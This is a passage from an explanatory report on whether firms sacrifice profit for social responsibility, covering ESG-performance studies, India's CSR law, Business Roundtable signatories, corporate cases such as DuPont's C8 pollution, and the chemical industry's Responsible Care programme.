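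This is probably the closest evidence available on how technology companies make such decisions, but it is slanted. Most of the studies were interviews, with 27 people on average, and people who agree to talk about responsible AI tend to be those who work on it and want more resources. Product managers might describe the same decisions differently. The researchers did not watch the budget meetings, and only two of the 161 studies were controlled experiments. Still, practitioners have made the same complaint since 2019, in different companies and to different interviewers. Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research, and they had no obvious reason to make the industry look worse than it is.

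### From the laboratory to the boardroom

A student who saves a mouse gives up €10 of her own money, while a chief executive who owns 1 percent of the dye works gives up $20,000 to prevent $5 million of damage. The executive gets a far better bargain if she cares about the damage at all. If price were the only difference between the two cases, laboratory results might make executives look more selfish than they would be.

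Other differences suggest the opposite, that the executive would be more willing than the student to cause harm. The executive can sincerely say that she owes the money to the shareholders, while the student's only reason for taking it is that she wants it. Companies promote people who meet their targets, whereas experimenters assign roles by lot. The student also knows exactly what will happen to the mouse, but the executive has only a consultant's estimate of between $1 million and $8 million in damage, and she is free to prefer the lower figure.

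She will not usually decide alone, either, because the board would normally vote on a filter costing $2 million. In their reply to Luetge and Rusch, Falk and Szech described a further experiment with mice in which people decided in groups, so no member could be sure that his own choice made the difference. They behaved worse than people who decided by themselves.

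## Statistical studies of what responsible firms do and earn

Since the early 1970s, researchers have compared firms' conduct with their accounts to see whether good conduct costs money. On average, the better-behaved firms earn slightly more. Joshua Margolis, Hillary Anger Elfenbein and James Walsh pooled 251 results for *Does It Pay to Be Good... And Does It Matter?* (2009) and found a weighted average correlation of 0.11 between social and financial performance, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation was smaller in studies from the most recent decade they covered.

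Friede, Busch and Bassen (2015), in *ESG and financial performance*, combined 60 earlier reviews covering about 2,200 studies. ESG stands for environmental, social and governance, the headings under which investors usually score companies. People who think responsibility pays often quote the finding that roughly 90 percent of the studies showed a "nonnegative" relationship with financial performance, a category that includes studies that found no relationship. In the reviews that simply counted results, 47.9 percent of the studies were positive, 6.9 percent were negative, and the other 45 percent were neutral or mixed. The average correlation was about 0.15, which means that the more responsible of two randomly chosen firms would also be the more profitable about 55 times in 100.

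The pool is also very broad. It includes studies of corporate governance, such as how a board supervises its managers, and these were the most likely to be positive. One of the pooled reviews, by Gaia Rubera and Ahmet Kirca, covers how innovative firms perform, and another, by Jens Unger and colleagues, covers entrepreneurs' education and experience. Firms that invent things and hire skilled people may well earn more, but this has no bearing on whether the dye works should buy its filter. Friede worked for Deutsche Asset & Wealth Management, an investment firm with an interest in the answer, although his two co-authors were at the University of Hamburg.

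Investors who buy shares in responsible firms do less well than the firms' accounts would suggest. Of the 155 portfolio studies that Friede and colleagues identified, only 15.5 percent found a positive relationship between responsibility and financial performance, against 56.7 percent of the other studies. Responsible firms may still be profitable, because if everyone knows that a firm earns more, its shares already cost more and a new buyer gets an ordinary return.

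Later research follows the same pattern. Researchers at New York University's business school surveyed 1,141 papers from 2015 to 2020, a period that produced as many articles as all the years before it, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Corporate Sustainability and Sustainable Finance Generate Better Financial Performance?* (2020). They conclude in *Does Sustainability Generate Better Financial Performance?* that managers have robust evidence for investing in sustainability, while ESG funds on average perform about as well as conventional ones.

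### Rich firms can afford it

Suppose one dye factory earns $100 million a year and spends $5 million of it to protect the river, with no financial return. Another earns $40 million and spends nothing on the river. Their profits are $95 million and $40 million, so the responsible factory looks more than twice as successful, even though protecting the river reduced its profit by $5 million. If a study includes enough pairs like this, it will find a positive correlation between responsibility and profit even though responsible spending lowers profit in every case.

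The measurements are unreliable too. Florian Berg, Julian Kölbel and Roberto Rigobon compared six ESG rating agencies in *Aggregate Confusion* (2022) and found that their scores for the same companies had an average correlation of only 0.54, whereas credit ratings from different agencies almost always agree. Most of the divergence came from agencies measuring the same thing differently, such as using either staff turnover or lawsuits to judge how a firm treats its workers. Because the scores differ, a researcher who finds no link between one agency's scores and firms' earnings can try another agency's.

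Journals also prefer striking results, so a study that finds no effect may never be published. To test for this bias, Friede and colleagues calculated how many unpublished null results it would take to make their average correlation statistically insignificant. It would take at least 717, which they thought too many to be plausible. But this test only checks whether the true correlation is above zero. If the true correlation were 0.05 and selective publication had raised the published average to 0.15, the test would not detect the difference.

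Even a flawless study of this kind could show only that strategic responsibility is profitable, not that firms sacrifice profit. Friede and colleagues did not separate altruistic from strategic motives in their data. Defenders of corporate responsibility can fairly use such results to show that good conduct is often affordable, and that a manager who refuses to consider it may be wasting shareholders' money.

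### Bubbles, tax cuts and close votes

To separate cause from effect, economists look for events that change either firms' finances or their conduct for reasons unrelated to the other. One was the internet bubble of the late 1990s, when firms that had struggled to raise money suddenly found eager investors. In *Financial Constraints on Corporate Goodness* (2012), Harrison Hong, Jeffrey Kubik and José Scheinkman found that these firms' responsibility scores temporarily rose relative to those of firms that had always had money. They concluded that good conduct is costly and that firms do more of it when they are doing well.

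This is good evidence that money leads to responsibility, and so that part of the famous correlation between the two arises this way rather than from responsibility making money. It does not establish that responsibility loses money. A firm that cannot borrow also puts off profitable projects, so spending on a filter that pays for itself in six years would rise and fall with a bubble just as spending on one that never does would.

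Caroline Flammer tested more directly whether social responsibility pays in *Does Corporate Social Responsibility Lead to Superior Financial Performance?* (2015). Shareholders of American companies can propose resolutions, such as one asking the company to report its emissions. A company where 50.5 percent of votes favour a resolution probably differs little from one where 49.5 percent do, so whether a resolution passes is close to random when the vote is this tight. Flammer compared companies on either side of the halfway line, a method called regression discontinuity design. She found that adopting a resolution that narrowly passed raised a company's share price by nearly 2 percent, and that profits, labour productivity and sales growth improved afterwards.

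The design is convincing for the resolutions it covers, but few social resolutions come close to a majority. Those that do win about half the votes, many of them cast by funds that care mainly about returns, so they are likely to be the cheap and sensible ones. A resolution for the dye works to spend $2 million that it would never recover would probably have failed by a wide margin, and so would have contributed nothing to Flammer's estimate.

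Cheng, Hong and Shue (2013), in *Do Managers Do Good with Other People's Money?*, used a tax cut to look for the managers Friedman worried about, those who are generous with shareholders' money. In 2003 the United States reduced the top tax rate on dividends from 35 to 15 percent, so a manager who owned shares in her firm kept more of any dividends it paid, and giving the firm's money away cost her more.

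The effect of the tax cut depends on how much of the firm the manager owns. If the chief executive of the dye works owns 1 percent, a $2 million filter costs her $13,000 in after-tax dividends at the old rate and $17,000 at the new one, which may be enough to change her mind. If she owns 0.01 percent, her cost rises from $130 to $170, and she will hardly notice. If she owns 40 percent, it rises from $520,000 to $680,000, but she would probably have refused the filter even at the old rate. So if managers had been buying good works for their own satisfaction, the tax cut should have had the most effect at firms where insiders owned a moderate share.

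That is roughly what Cheng and his colleagues found. By the end of 2004, responsibility scores at firms with moderate insider ownership had fallen by 0.22 of a standard deviation more than at firms with high ownership, and this difference had grown to 0.29 by the end of 2006. The scores had also fallen by 0.14 more than at firms with low ownership by the end of 2004, but that difference was only weakly significant and had shrunk to 0.10 by the end of 2006.

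They then used close votes, as Flammer did, but on resolutions that gave shareholders more control over managers. Responsibility scores grew about a third of a standard deviation less at firms where these resolutions narrowly passed than at firms where they narrowly failed. In the version published in 2023, Cheng and colleagues added that the firms whose scores fell most after the tax cut also rose most in value.

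The findings from the two sets of close votes can both be right. Flammer studied conduct that shareholders asked for, while Cheng and his colleagues studied the last dollar that managers chose to spend. Cheng's team stresses that its result applies only to this marginal spending, so a firm's first efforts may pay well even if its later ones don't pay at all.

Their results support Friedman's complaint that executives spend other people's money. They are also the best statistical evidence that some firms do sacrifice profit, since they suggest that managers spent money on good works and shareholders never got it back. The results fit less well with Friedman's prediction that the market would soon stop such managers, because it took a change in the tax law or a shareholder vote to rein them in. None of this shows whether the money did any good, since a manager makes the company less valuable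 whether she pays for her favourite museum or cleans the river.

Allen Ferrell, Hao Liang and Luc Renneboog found the opposite about managers in *Socially Responsible Firms* (2016). Among companies in many countries, responsibility scores were higher where there were fewer signs that managers were wasting money. Cheng and colleagues describe the evidence on the question as mixed.

### India's 2 percent rule

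In 2013 India passed a law that asked companies above a certain size to spend at least 2 percent of their profit on social causes or explain why they had not. Companies usually come under the law because their net profit reaches 50 million rupees, which is less than $1 million, according to the law professors Dhammika Dharmapala and Vikramaditya Khanna on Oxford Law Blogs. Researchers could therefore compare firms just above that threshold, which had to comply or explain, with similar firms just below it.

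Manchiraju and Rajgopal (2017) found in *Does Corporate Social Responsibility (CSR) Create Shareholder Value?* that the law cut the share prices of the affected firms by 4.1 percent on average. A company that gives away 2 percent of its profit every year and gets nothing in return should be worth about 2 percent less, which is only about half the fall they found. Investors may have expected the government to ask for more later, or the estimate may be imprecise.

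The result is evidence against the claim that all firms would profit from being more responsible. It is weaker evidence against the claim that responsibility is profitable for the firms that choose it, because most of these firms had not chosen it. Companies that spent more on advertising did not lose value, perhaps because they could tell customers about their good works, but the dye works has no such customers.

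Dharmapala and Khanna found in *The Impact of Mandated Corporate Social Responsibility* that firms that had been giving less than 2 percent gave more after the law, but large firms that had been giving more than 2 percent cut back. These large firms already met the requirement, so if they had been giving because they cared about the causes, they had no obvious reason to give less.

Dharmapala and Khanna's explanation for the cuts is that companies had given generously to set themselves apart, which no longer worked once every large firm was giving. A simpler explanation is that managers took the amount set by the law as enough. On either account, much of the earlier giving depended on what others thought of it.

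Shivaram Rajgopal and Prasanna Tantri similarly found that giving suffered when it became a matter of compliance, according to Columbia Business School's summary of their research. Rajgopal told the school that people "start gaming the system, they start doing the bare minimum".

This does not show that laws in general drive out good conduct. The Indian rule makes firms spend money on causes such as schools and health, and does not count what they do in the normal course of business, so a filter on the works' own waste pipe would probably not qualify. A limit on the discharge would work differently, because a firm that had already fitted a filter could not respond by polluting up to the average.

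### What the Roundtable's signatories did

In August 2019, 181 chief executives promised to run their companies for all stakeholders. For *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* (2020), Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita, then at Harvard Law School, asked 173 of the companies who had approved the decision to sign. Of the 48 that replied, 47 said the chief executive and one said the board. Boards normally approve major changes of direction, so Bebchuk and Tallarita inferred that the chief executives had not thought they were making one.

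The signatories' defenders can accept the finding but reject the inference. The executives said that the statement described how they already ran their companies, and such a description doesn't need a board vote. That is a reasonable answer, but if the companies were already doing everything the statement promised, signing it changed nothing, and an outsider who wants to know how a company will treat a river should look at what it discharges rather than whether it signed.

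In *Will Corporations Deliver Value to All Stakeholders?* (2022), Bebchuk and Tallarita next reviewed the documents of more than 130 companies that had signed the statement. The companies' bylaws and governance guidelines still put shareholders first, and directors' pay still rose with the share price. When shareholders proposed steps to carry out the statement, most companies replied that it required no changes.

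The defenders have a better case here. Lawyers write governance guidelines to fit company law, and in Delaware directors may look after other people only as a means to long-term shareholder value. A company that wrote anything else into its guidelines would risk a lawsuit, however well it treated its workers. The guidelines show that signatories did not bind themselves to put anyone before shareholders, but the guidelines are weak evidence of how those companies behaved.

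In *Do Socially Responsible Firms Walk the Talk?*, Aneesh Raghunandan and Shivaram Rajgopal examined conduct directly by comparing signatories with other firms in the same industries. They found that the signatories had broken environmental and labour rules more often, paid more in penalties, and spent more on lobbying. But members of the Roundtable run some of the largest companies in America, and a company with more factories faces more inspections, which give regulators more chances to find violations. Researchers can adjust for size, but few companies are as large as the largest signatories. Most of the violations also came before the promise, so they are better evidence of which companies signed than of how signing affected them. A company with a poor record might sign because it means to improve, or because it needs the publicity.

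The most revealing test is the sale of a company. Shareholders who sell for cash gain nothing from the workers' later goodwill, so anything a board obtains for the workers in the sale is unlikely to be meant to benefit the shareholders. Directors of Delaware companies must take the best price when they sell for cash, but more than half the American states have passed statutes that let directors consider employees, suppliers and communities when they sell.

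*For Whom Corporate Leaders Bargain* (2021), by Bebchuk, Tallarita and Kobi Kastiel, examined more than 100 sales to private equity firms by companies under such statutes. Directors had negotiated gains for shareholders, and often large payments and continued jobs for executives. They had obtained very little for anyone else, even though a new owner might close sites or cut staff. *Stakeholder Capitalism in the Time of COVID* (2023), by the same three scholars, reported similar results for large acquisitions agreed during the pandemic, after the Roundtable's statement and when many workers feared for their jobs.

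When the law let directors favour stakeholders and they had nothing to gain from it, they rarely did so, partly for innocent reasons. A promise not to dismiss anyone for five years could ruin a company whose market collapsed, so a careful buyer would refuse it or pay much less for the company. Many buyers also want to keep the staff, in which case a written guarantee adds little. But directors could have asked for narrower protections, such as better severance pay for anyone dismissed in the first two years, and they usually secured detailed protections for themselves.

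### Charity in the right district

Gifts to charity look like the clearest case of profit sacrifice, because the company gets no product in return for the money. In *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (2020), Marianne Bertrand, Matilde Bombardini, Raymond Fisman and Francesco Trebbi tested whether companies get something else in return. They matched grants from large American companies' charitable foundations to the politicians who represented the places that received the money.

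A company's foundation gave more in a congressional district after the district's representative joined a committee that dealt with the company's business. When a representative left office, giving in the district fell. Charities with a politician on the board were much more likely to receive a grant than similar charities without one. Any one of these patterns might have another cause, but together they closely resemble the way companies distribute money through political action committees, which make openly declared contributions to election campaigns.

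Bertrand and her colleagues estimated that 6.3 percent of corporate charitable giving may be politically motivated. Some of the rest may be genuine charity, but the politically motivated share would still be about two and a half times what companies give through political action committees. Voters do not see these gifts as political money, and taxpayers help pay for them because they are exempt from tax.

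In a later paper, *Hall of Mirrors* (2021), the same four economists and Brad Hackinen studied what the charities did afterwards. American regulators invite comments on proposed rules. Shortly after receiving a company's grant, a charity became more likely to comment on the same rules as the company, and its comments resembled the company's more closely than other charities' did. A regulator who reads both may think two independent parties agree.

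If the dye works gave $50,000 to a river charity whose director then told the regulator that filters were unnecessary, most ratings would count the gift as good conduct, even though it would leave the farmers downstream worse off.

### Many studies, few datasets

The small positive correlation between responsibility and profit is well established, whatever its cause, because studies have found it in different decades, countries and industries. But the 2,200 studies contain far fewer than 2,200 independent tests, since many of them use the same large American companies and the same few rating agencies. Many studies have also found that ESG funds perform about as well as other funds.

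The evidence on generous managers is weaker than it looks. Hong, Kubik and Scheinkman and Cheng and colleagues all relied on scores from one agency, Kinder, Lydenberg and Domini (KLD), whose analysts raised a firm's score for strengths and lowered it for concerns. In *How Well Do Social Ratings Actually Measure Corporate Social Responsibility?* (2009), Aaron Chatterji, David Levine and Michael Toffel compared KLD's environmental scores with actual pollution. They found that the concerns summarised past pollution fairly well, but the strengths did not predict later pollution.

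Cheng and his colleagues argue that random errors in the scores would make their estimates less precise without biasing them. That is correct, but the errors may not be random. If managers with more money at stake cut spending on glossy reports and awards but kept their pollution filters running, the scores would fall in the same way without any increase in pollution.

The Indian results come from one law in one country, and the comparison at the threshold applies mainly to fairly small companies. The evidence on the Roundtable's signatories concerns one statement, and much of it comes from Bebchuk and Tallarita, who had argued against stakeholder governance from the start. The estimate for political charity depends on American foundations, which have to publish their grants. Companies can also give directly, and those gifts are much harder to trace.

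## Case histories of firms that faced a costly choice

For a few famous decisions, company records, interviews and court papers show at least part of what managers expected their choice to cost.

### Merck's free drug

River blindness is a tropical disease in which parasitic worms cause severe itching and eventually blindness. In 1978 William Campbell, a scientist at the American drug company Merck, suggested that ivermectin, a drug for animals, might also work against the disease in people. Merck knew that the patients were too poor to pay for it. According to Merck's timeline, human trials began in 1981, and in 1987 the chief executive, Roy Vagelos, promised to give the drug away, "as much as needed, for as long as needed". *The Mectizan Donation Program Celebrates 35 Years* (Lawrence, 2022) reports that the company had shipped 11 billion tablets by 2022.

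Merck lost no sales by giving the drug away, because the patients could not have bought it. It did have to pay to make the tablets and help deliver them, which Edmans says in *Grow the Pie* would cost its investors millions. Merck was then earning hundreds of millions a year. It also won admiration that probably helped it recruit scientists.

Even so, this was probably a real sacrifice. Merck's promise had no limit, though a smaller gift with an end date would have earned much of the same praise. Vagelos turned to the company's money only after other funders refused to pay, so he wanted patients to get the drug even if Merck had to pay for it. The institutions that owned most of the shares did not force him out. Shareholders could not easily have done the same good with their dividends, because Merck held the patent.

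### The Tylenol recall

In the autumn of 1982, seven people in the Chicago area died after taking capsules of the painkiller Tylenol that someone had laced with cyanide. Investigators concluded that the poisoner had tampered with bottles already in the shops, so the manufacturer, Johnson & Johnson, was not at fault. About a week after the first deaths, the company recalled every bottle of the capsules in the United States, some 31 million bottles with a retail value of more than $100 million.

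Managers still cite Johnson & Johnson's 1982 recall of Tylenol, after seven people died from poisoned capsules, as an example of a company putting customers before profit. But the deaths led the national news, and Tylenol's share of the painkiller market fell from about 35 percent to under 10 percent within weeks. If the company had left the capsules on sale and another person had died, it might have lost the brand for good. It brought Tylenol back in sealed packaging and regained most of its market share within about a year.

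Managers who cared only about long-term profit would probably have ordered the same recall. The managers who ordered it may still have been sincere, but the case doesn't show what they would have done if the recall had been bad for business.

### Dick's Sporting Goods and guns

In February 2018 a gunman killed 17 people at a school in Parkland, Florida. He had bought a shotgun from the retailer Dick's Sporting Goods a few months earlier, though he did not use it in the attack. Ed Stack, the chief executive and the founder's son, then took assault-style rifles out of all the company's shops and stopped selling any gun to people under 21.

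Stack's team forecast $250 million in lost sales, according to TriplePundit. Bloomberg's *Restricting Gun Sales Cost Dick's $150 Million Last Year* (2019) reports that the company later put the figure at $150 million, or 1.7 percent of annual revenue. Wahba (2019), in *How Dick’s sporting goods is building a post-gun future*, gives about $300 million. The customers who applauded the decision soon drifted away, but Stack told Bloomberg that the hatred lasted.

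Dick's Sporting Goods gave up less profit than its lost sales suggest, because guns have much thinner margins than its other goods. Gun sales were already falling across the country, and when Dick's replaced hunting gear with team sports equipment in ten shops, sales there rose. The company raised its earnings forecast three times that year. The policy may therefore have cost little, and may have hastened a change that made business sense anyway.

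Whether Stack made a sacrifice, however, depends on what he expected at the time. He said, "I don't really care what the financial implication is," which Zingales uses as evidence that owners want more than money. TriplePundit cites a Harvard case study that describes him and his team weighing the risks and benefits carefully. Both accounts could be true, since he could have worked out the cost and then decided to accept it. The most convincing evidence of a sacrifice is a small detail in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019), which reported that Dick's turned about $5 million worth of unsold weapons into scrap metal when it could have returned them to the manufacturers.

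Stack could ignore other investors because he and his relatives held a class of shares with ten votes each, which gave them about three quarters of the votes. But many gun buyers went to competing chains such as Cabela's and Bass Pro, which reduced the harm his policy could prevent. He also lobbied for gun laws that would bind everyone.

### Patagonia's new owners

In September 2022 Yvon Chouinard, founder of the outdoor clothing company Patagonia, and his family gave away the whole company, then worth about $3 billion. The voting shares, 2 percent of the total, went to a trust set up to protect the company's purpose. The other 98 percent went to the Holdfast Collective, a non-profit that spends Patagonia's dividends on environmental causes.

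Critics pointed out that by giving the company away instead of selling it, the family avoided a tax bill that the press estimated at around $700 million. But a sale would still have left them with more than $2 billion after tax, so the tax saving cannot explain the gift. The family did keep a good deal of influence because it guides the trust.

Patagonia's owner gave away his own property, and Friedman did not object to owners doing that. The gift is little evidence of whether Patagonia's managers give up profit from day to day, since the more the company earns, the more its new owner has to spend. But it did protect the company from amoral drift, because no bidder can now buy the votes.

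### DuPont and C8

The chemical company DuPont faced a choice much like the one at the dye works. From 1951 to 2013, its plant in West Virginia used the chemical C8, or PFOA, to make the non-stick coating Teflon, and released C8 into the air, the ground and the Ohio River. Shapira and Zingales reconstructed the decision in *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (2017), using internal papers that came out in lawsuits, and published a fuller analysis under the same title (2026).

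By 1984 DuPont knew that C8 damaged animals' livers, built up in human blood and did not break down. When its supplier, 3M, reported birth defects in rats, DuPont checked seven babies whose mothers had worked with C8 and found that two had defects of the eyes or nostrils. It moved women out of the unit but told neither the regulator nor the neighbours. Then its employees quietly collected tap water from the surrounding area and found C8 in it.

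In May 1984 the heads of nine business units met to consider whether to stop using C8, an option they understood the medical and legal departments to favour, keep using it but incinerate the waste, or carry on as before. They carried on, and the company more than doubled production.

Giving up C8 would have put $100 million to $200 million of profit a year at risk. The incinerator would have cost only $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run, which Shapira and Zingales value at $18.8 million in 1984 money. They estimate the harm to health at $369 million, so the incinerator was clearly worth building for society. That estimate is deliberately low, covering only six diseases among the 70,000 people with the most exposure.

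For DuPont's shareholders, the cost of polluting was whatever the company would have to pay if someone found out. By 2017 that cost had reached about $1.1 billion, mostly in settlements. A bill due decades later can be covered with much less money now, because money set aside for it earns interest. Safe government debt paid 9.8 percent in 1984. At that rate, DuPont could have met its largest settlement, $670 million in 2017, by setting aside about $31 million in 1984. The 1984 value of all its legal costs was about $100 million.

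If *p* is the chance of being caught, polluting had an expected cost of *p* × $100 million, while the incinerator had a certain cost of $18.8 million. Polluting was therefore the cheaper choice whenever

*p* < 18.8 / 100, or about 19 percent.

The break-even chance is probably a little too high, because $18.8 million is roughly what the incinerator costs if it runs forever. If it runs only until 2013, when DuPont gave up C8, the cost is closer to $15 million and the break-even chance is about 15 percent. Including damage to the company's reputation, which the calculation omits, would lower the break-even chance further.

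Shapira and Zingales argue that executives in 1984 would have put the chance of paying below 19 percent, because DuPont paid only after a run of unlikely events:

- Farmers whose cattle had died found, through a family connection, a lawyer named Robert Bilott who normally defended chemical companies and knew how to read their files.
- DuPont's own lawyers wrote frank emails without realising that a court could make the company hand them over.
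- West Virginia's highest court had just allowed people exposed to a poison to claim the cost of medical monitoring before they fell ill.
- Bilott's team spent settlement money on paying residents $400 each for blood tests and interviews, and the resulting study linked C8 to six diseases.

If each of these had an even chance, all four together had a chance of about 6 percent.

This is the weakest part of the argument, because almost any event looks improbable once someone has listed all the steps that led to it. The multiplication gives only the chance of exposure by this one route, but another lawyer, a journalist or an employee might have exposed DuPont by a different one. In fact, Bilott learned of C8 only because 3M announced it was phasing the chemical out, after a 3M employee had gone to the regulator.

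It is also unclear how deliberate the choice was. A memo of the 1984 meeting records a consensus that long exposure to low levels of C8 was not a health hazard. Insiders called the chemical the company's "number one legal issue", but Shapira and Zingales date the phrase to the 1980s in one passage and the early 1990s in another. If the executives expected smaller penalties, though, the incinerator would have looked even less worthwhile.

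Preventing the harm would have cost about 5 percent as much as the harm itself. By Hart and Zingales's rule, an owner who counted a dollar of damage to strangers as a loss of six cents to herself would have paid for it. Either the decision-makers cared less than that, or they did not let themselves believe in the damage. They certainly avoided learning more. When the company's scientists asked in 1991 for money to study the effects of C8, executives decided to "do the study after we are sued".

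### Why nothing stopped DuPont

Lawsuits came too late to matter much in 1984. There are about 85,000 chemicals on the market, and people who fall ill from one seldom know it exists. Companies can also offer victims more money to stay silent, which keeps other victims from finding out.

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, which DuPont had helped shape, treated chemicals already in use as safe until the regulator had evidence of a substantial risk. Most of that evidence was in the companies' own files. When DuPont measured C8 in drinking water above its own limit of 1 part per billion, it raised the limit to 150. The state official who signed an early agreement with DuPont later joined the consulting firm the company hired to carry it out. In 2005 the federal regulator settled with DuPont for $16.5 million over the information it had withheld, much less than three months' profit from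 Teflon at the 1984 estimate.

The risk to reputation failed to deter DuPont for more personal reasons. Many local people depended on the plant for work, and the local press depended on it for advertising. Neighbours shunned the Tennants, the farmers who sued first, at church. By the time the national press took up the story in 2003, 19 of the 29 directors from 1984 had died or retired. Chad Holliday, who ran DuPont for most of the 2000s, wrote a well-received book on sustainable business and went on to chair Bank of America and Shell. DuPont did well in environmental ratings throughout.

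### Danone's purpose and its chief executive

In June 2020 the shareholders of the French food company Danone voted to write social and environmental aims into its statutes, with 99.4 percent in favour. Emmanuel Faber, the chairman and chief executive, told them that they had toppled the statue of Milton Friedman. Nine months later the board removed him from both posts.

*Shareholder Activism for Profit and Purpose* (Christie, 2022) describes the campaign against Danone's chief executive, Emmanuel Faber, by Bluebell, a hedge fund with about €70 million in assets. Bluebell and another critic, Artisan Partners, together owned less than 6 percent of Danone, according to The Conversation, but institutions owned 78 percent, and several had already complained in private. Danone's shares had risen 2.7 percent since Faber's appointment in 2014, while Nestlé's had risen 45 percent and Unilever's 72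 percent. Bluebell said both competitors were also committed to sustainability.

Nobody has identified a decision by Danone, comparable to DuPont's over its incinerator, that lowered profits for the public's benefit. Even so, people who think markets punish responsible firms often cite Emmanuel Faber's removal from the company. INSEAD's *Emmanuel Faber at Danone* (2022) notes that the pandemic hurt Danone's bottled-water business while other large food companies thrived. Columbia Business School records that some observers blamed market conditions unrelated to social spending.

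The 99.4 percent vote cost shareholders nothing, and it did not mean that they would accept lower returns. Cantale (2021) calls activism "a low-cost version of acquisition", and on that view investors can push a company towards profit without anyone buying it. The statutes stayed in place after Faber was ousted, and Pioneers Post's *How ousted boss Emmanuel Faber future-proofed Danone’s mission* (2021) argues that they will make it hard for his successors to change course.

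### Control, cost and who would find out

Who controlled the company explains some of these outcomes. Stack had the votes to ignore investors, Chouinard's family owned the company, and Faber had neither protection. But Merck, Johnson & Johnson and DuPont behaved very differently from one another, even though professional managers ran all three and no founder held a majority of the votes at any of them.

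The size of the cost explains firms' choices less than one might expect. DuPont's incinerator would have cost at most 1 percent of the yearly profit from Teflon, a smaller burden than Stack thought he was accepting, and it would have prevented harm near the company's own plant.

The firms' choices fit better with how visible the harm was and how soon people would find out. The whole country knew about the Tylenol deaths and the Parkland shooting within days. Merck could expect public thanks for its gift. DuPont's neighbours had never heard of C8, and the company would have earned no credit for the incinerator, because announcing it would have meant admitting what was in the water. Shapira and Zingales conclude that fear for reputation restrains firms when harm is immediate, concentrated and certain, but fails when it is delayed, dispersed and uncertain.

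Two of the admired companies later faced harms of the second kind. Merck sold the painkiller Vioxx from 1999 until 2004, when it withdrew the drug after a trial confirmed a higher risk of heart attacks and strokes. An earlier trial had pointed to the danger in 2000. Heart attacks are common, so no single patient could know that the drug was to blame. Merck paid $4.85 billion to settle the lawsuits, without admitting fault. Shapira and Zingales cite researchers who accuse Johnson & Johnson of hiding information about asbestos in its talc, which the company denies. Johnson & Johnson also agreed to pay up to $5 billion over its part in the American opioid epidemic, again without admitting wrongdoing. The managers had changed since the 1980s, so the comparison with the companies' earlier conduct is imperfect, but these cases make it hard to sort companies into good and bad citizens.

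### How common is either kind of conduct?

Six famous cases cannot show whether firms can be expected to put the public interest before profit. Writers on business ethics retell the Merck and Tylenol stories because they are inspiring, and Shapira and Zingales chose DuPont because a respected company with money to spare seemed among the least likely to do serious harm. They make no claim about how many other companies behave the same way. The documents they used are public only because someone sued, so a company that polluted in the same way but was never sued would not appear in any collection of cases.

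Their research gives a rough idea of how much companies leave undisclosed. In 1991 the federal regulator offered chemical companies a limited amnesty for reporting risks they should have disclosed earlier. The companies sent in 11,000 reports, four times as many as in the previous 15 years combined. Many of those may have described minor risks, but DuPont was evidently not the only company withholding such information.

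Generosity that firms don't publicize is just as hard to count, because boards have reason to record it as investment and no plaintiff's lawyer would request the minutes.

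## How voluntary industry programmes worked before AI

Ten dye works on one river share a reputation because people downstream rarely know whose chemical is in the water. One careless works can therefore bring boycotts and new laws on all ten. An industry in this position has a reason to police its members that a single firm lacks.

### Free riders and bad company

Suppose each filter earns the valley $3 million in goodwill, spread equally over the ten works. An owner who pays $2 million for a filter gets back only $300,000 from it. If all ten works fit filters, each owner spends $2 million and gets back $3 million, so every owner wants a joint pledge to succeed. But each does best if the other nine keep the pledge and she breaks it, because she then collects $2.7 million without buying a filter. Economists call this free riding, and it is less of a problem for large firms. A company that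 owned seven of the ten works would get back $2.1 million on every filter, so it would fit all seven whatever the others did.

A pledge also attracts the dirtiest firms. They have the most to gain from signing, because neighbours and regulators are already watching them, and after a spill their lawyers can cite the pledge as proof that they took care. Once they have signed and the pressure eases, they may do less to prevent pollution than before. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) discusses these dangers together with free riding, and notes that the whole industry, rather than the firm at fault, often suffers for a failure.

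Expelling bad members is a weak remedy because, as Jennifer Nash points out, a firm can benefit from a trade association's lobbying without belonging to it. Competition law, which stops firms from acting together against a rival, also limits how far an association can punish anyone. *Policing pollution*, an Australian study of the chemical industry by the Criminology Research Council, suggests that most firms' willing compliance may depend on someone forcing the few free riders to comply.

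### Responsible Care

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. By 1990 only 14 percent of the American public had a favourable opinion of the chemical industry, down from 30 percent in 1980, and most people did not distinguish one company from another. The industry's main trade association launched a programme called Responsible Care in 1989 and required all its members to adopt it.

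The programme's codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no limit on what a plant could emit. Members had to keep reducing waste by an amount they chose themselves, so a drive to use less office paper could have counted. Chief executives signed a yearly assessment of their own company's progress. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but in the programme's first decade it never did.

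In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox examined about 1,500 chemical firms and their 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996. They used the Toxic Release Inventory, a public register in which American factories have to report their emissions of listed chemicals. They weighted each chemical by its danger, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of rubbing alcohol. Then they estimated how much each plant would normally emit in a year for its size and line of business, and scored it by how far its actual emissions were above or below that estimate.

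The firms that joined were larger and better known than non-members, as the theory of free riding predicts. They also polluted more than other firms of similar size in the same line of business. After joining, they improved more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between firms, the gap in improvement was no longer statistically significant, but few firms had joined or left during those years, so the test had little power to detect an effect. King and Lenox concluded that the programme had not helped its members to improve faster, but were more cautious about whether it had slowed them down.

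The industry's emissions fell by nearly half over the period. Non-members began improving faster after 1990, while members continued at their old rate. The programme may have spurred non-members more than members, perhaps by drawing campaigners' attention to them. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier than they were compared with non-members.

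*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) dealt more directly with the problem that firms choose whether to join. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives an example. Dow Chemical might join the programme because of pressure over a plant in New Jersey, which would also make its Louisiana plant a member for reasons unrelated to Louisiana. Comparing plants like the Louisiana one with similar plants outside the programme gives a fairer test. In the published version, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent between 1988 and 2001, enough to offset about four years of the industry's usual progress. The draft, which used a somewhat smaller sample and measured pollution per employee, also found no improvement, but it found an increase in only some of its tests, so the lack of improvement is better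 established than the size of the increase.

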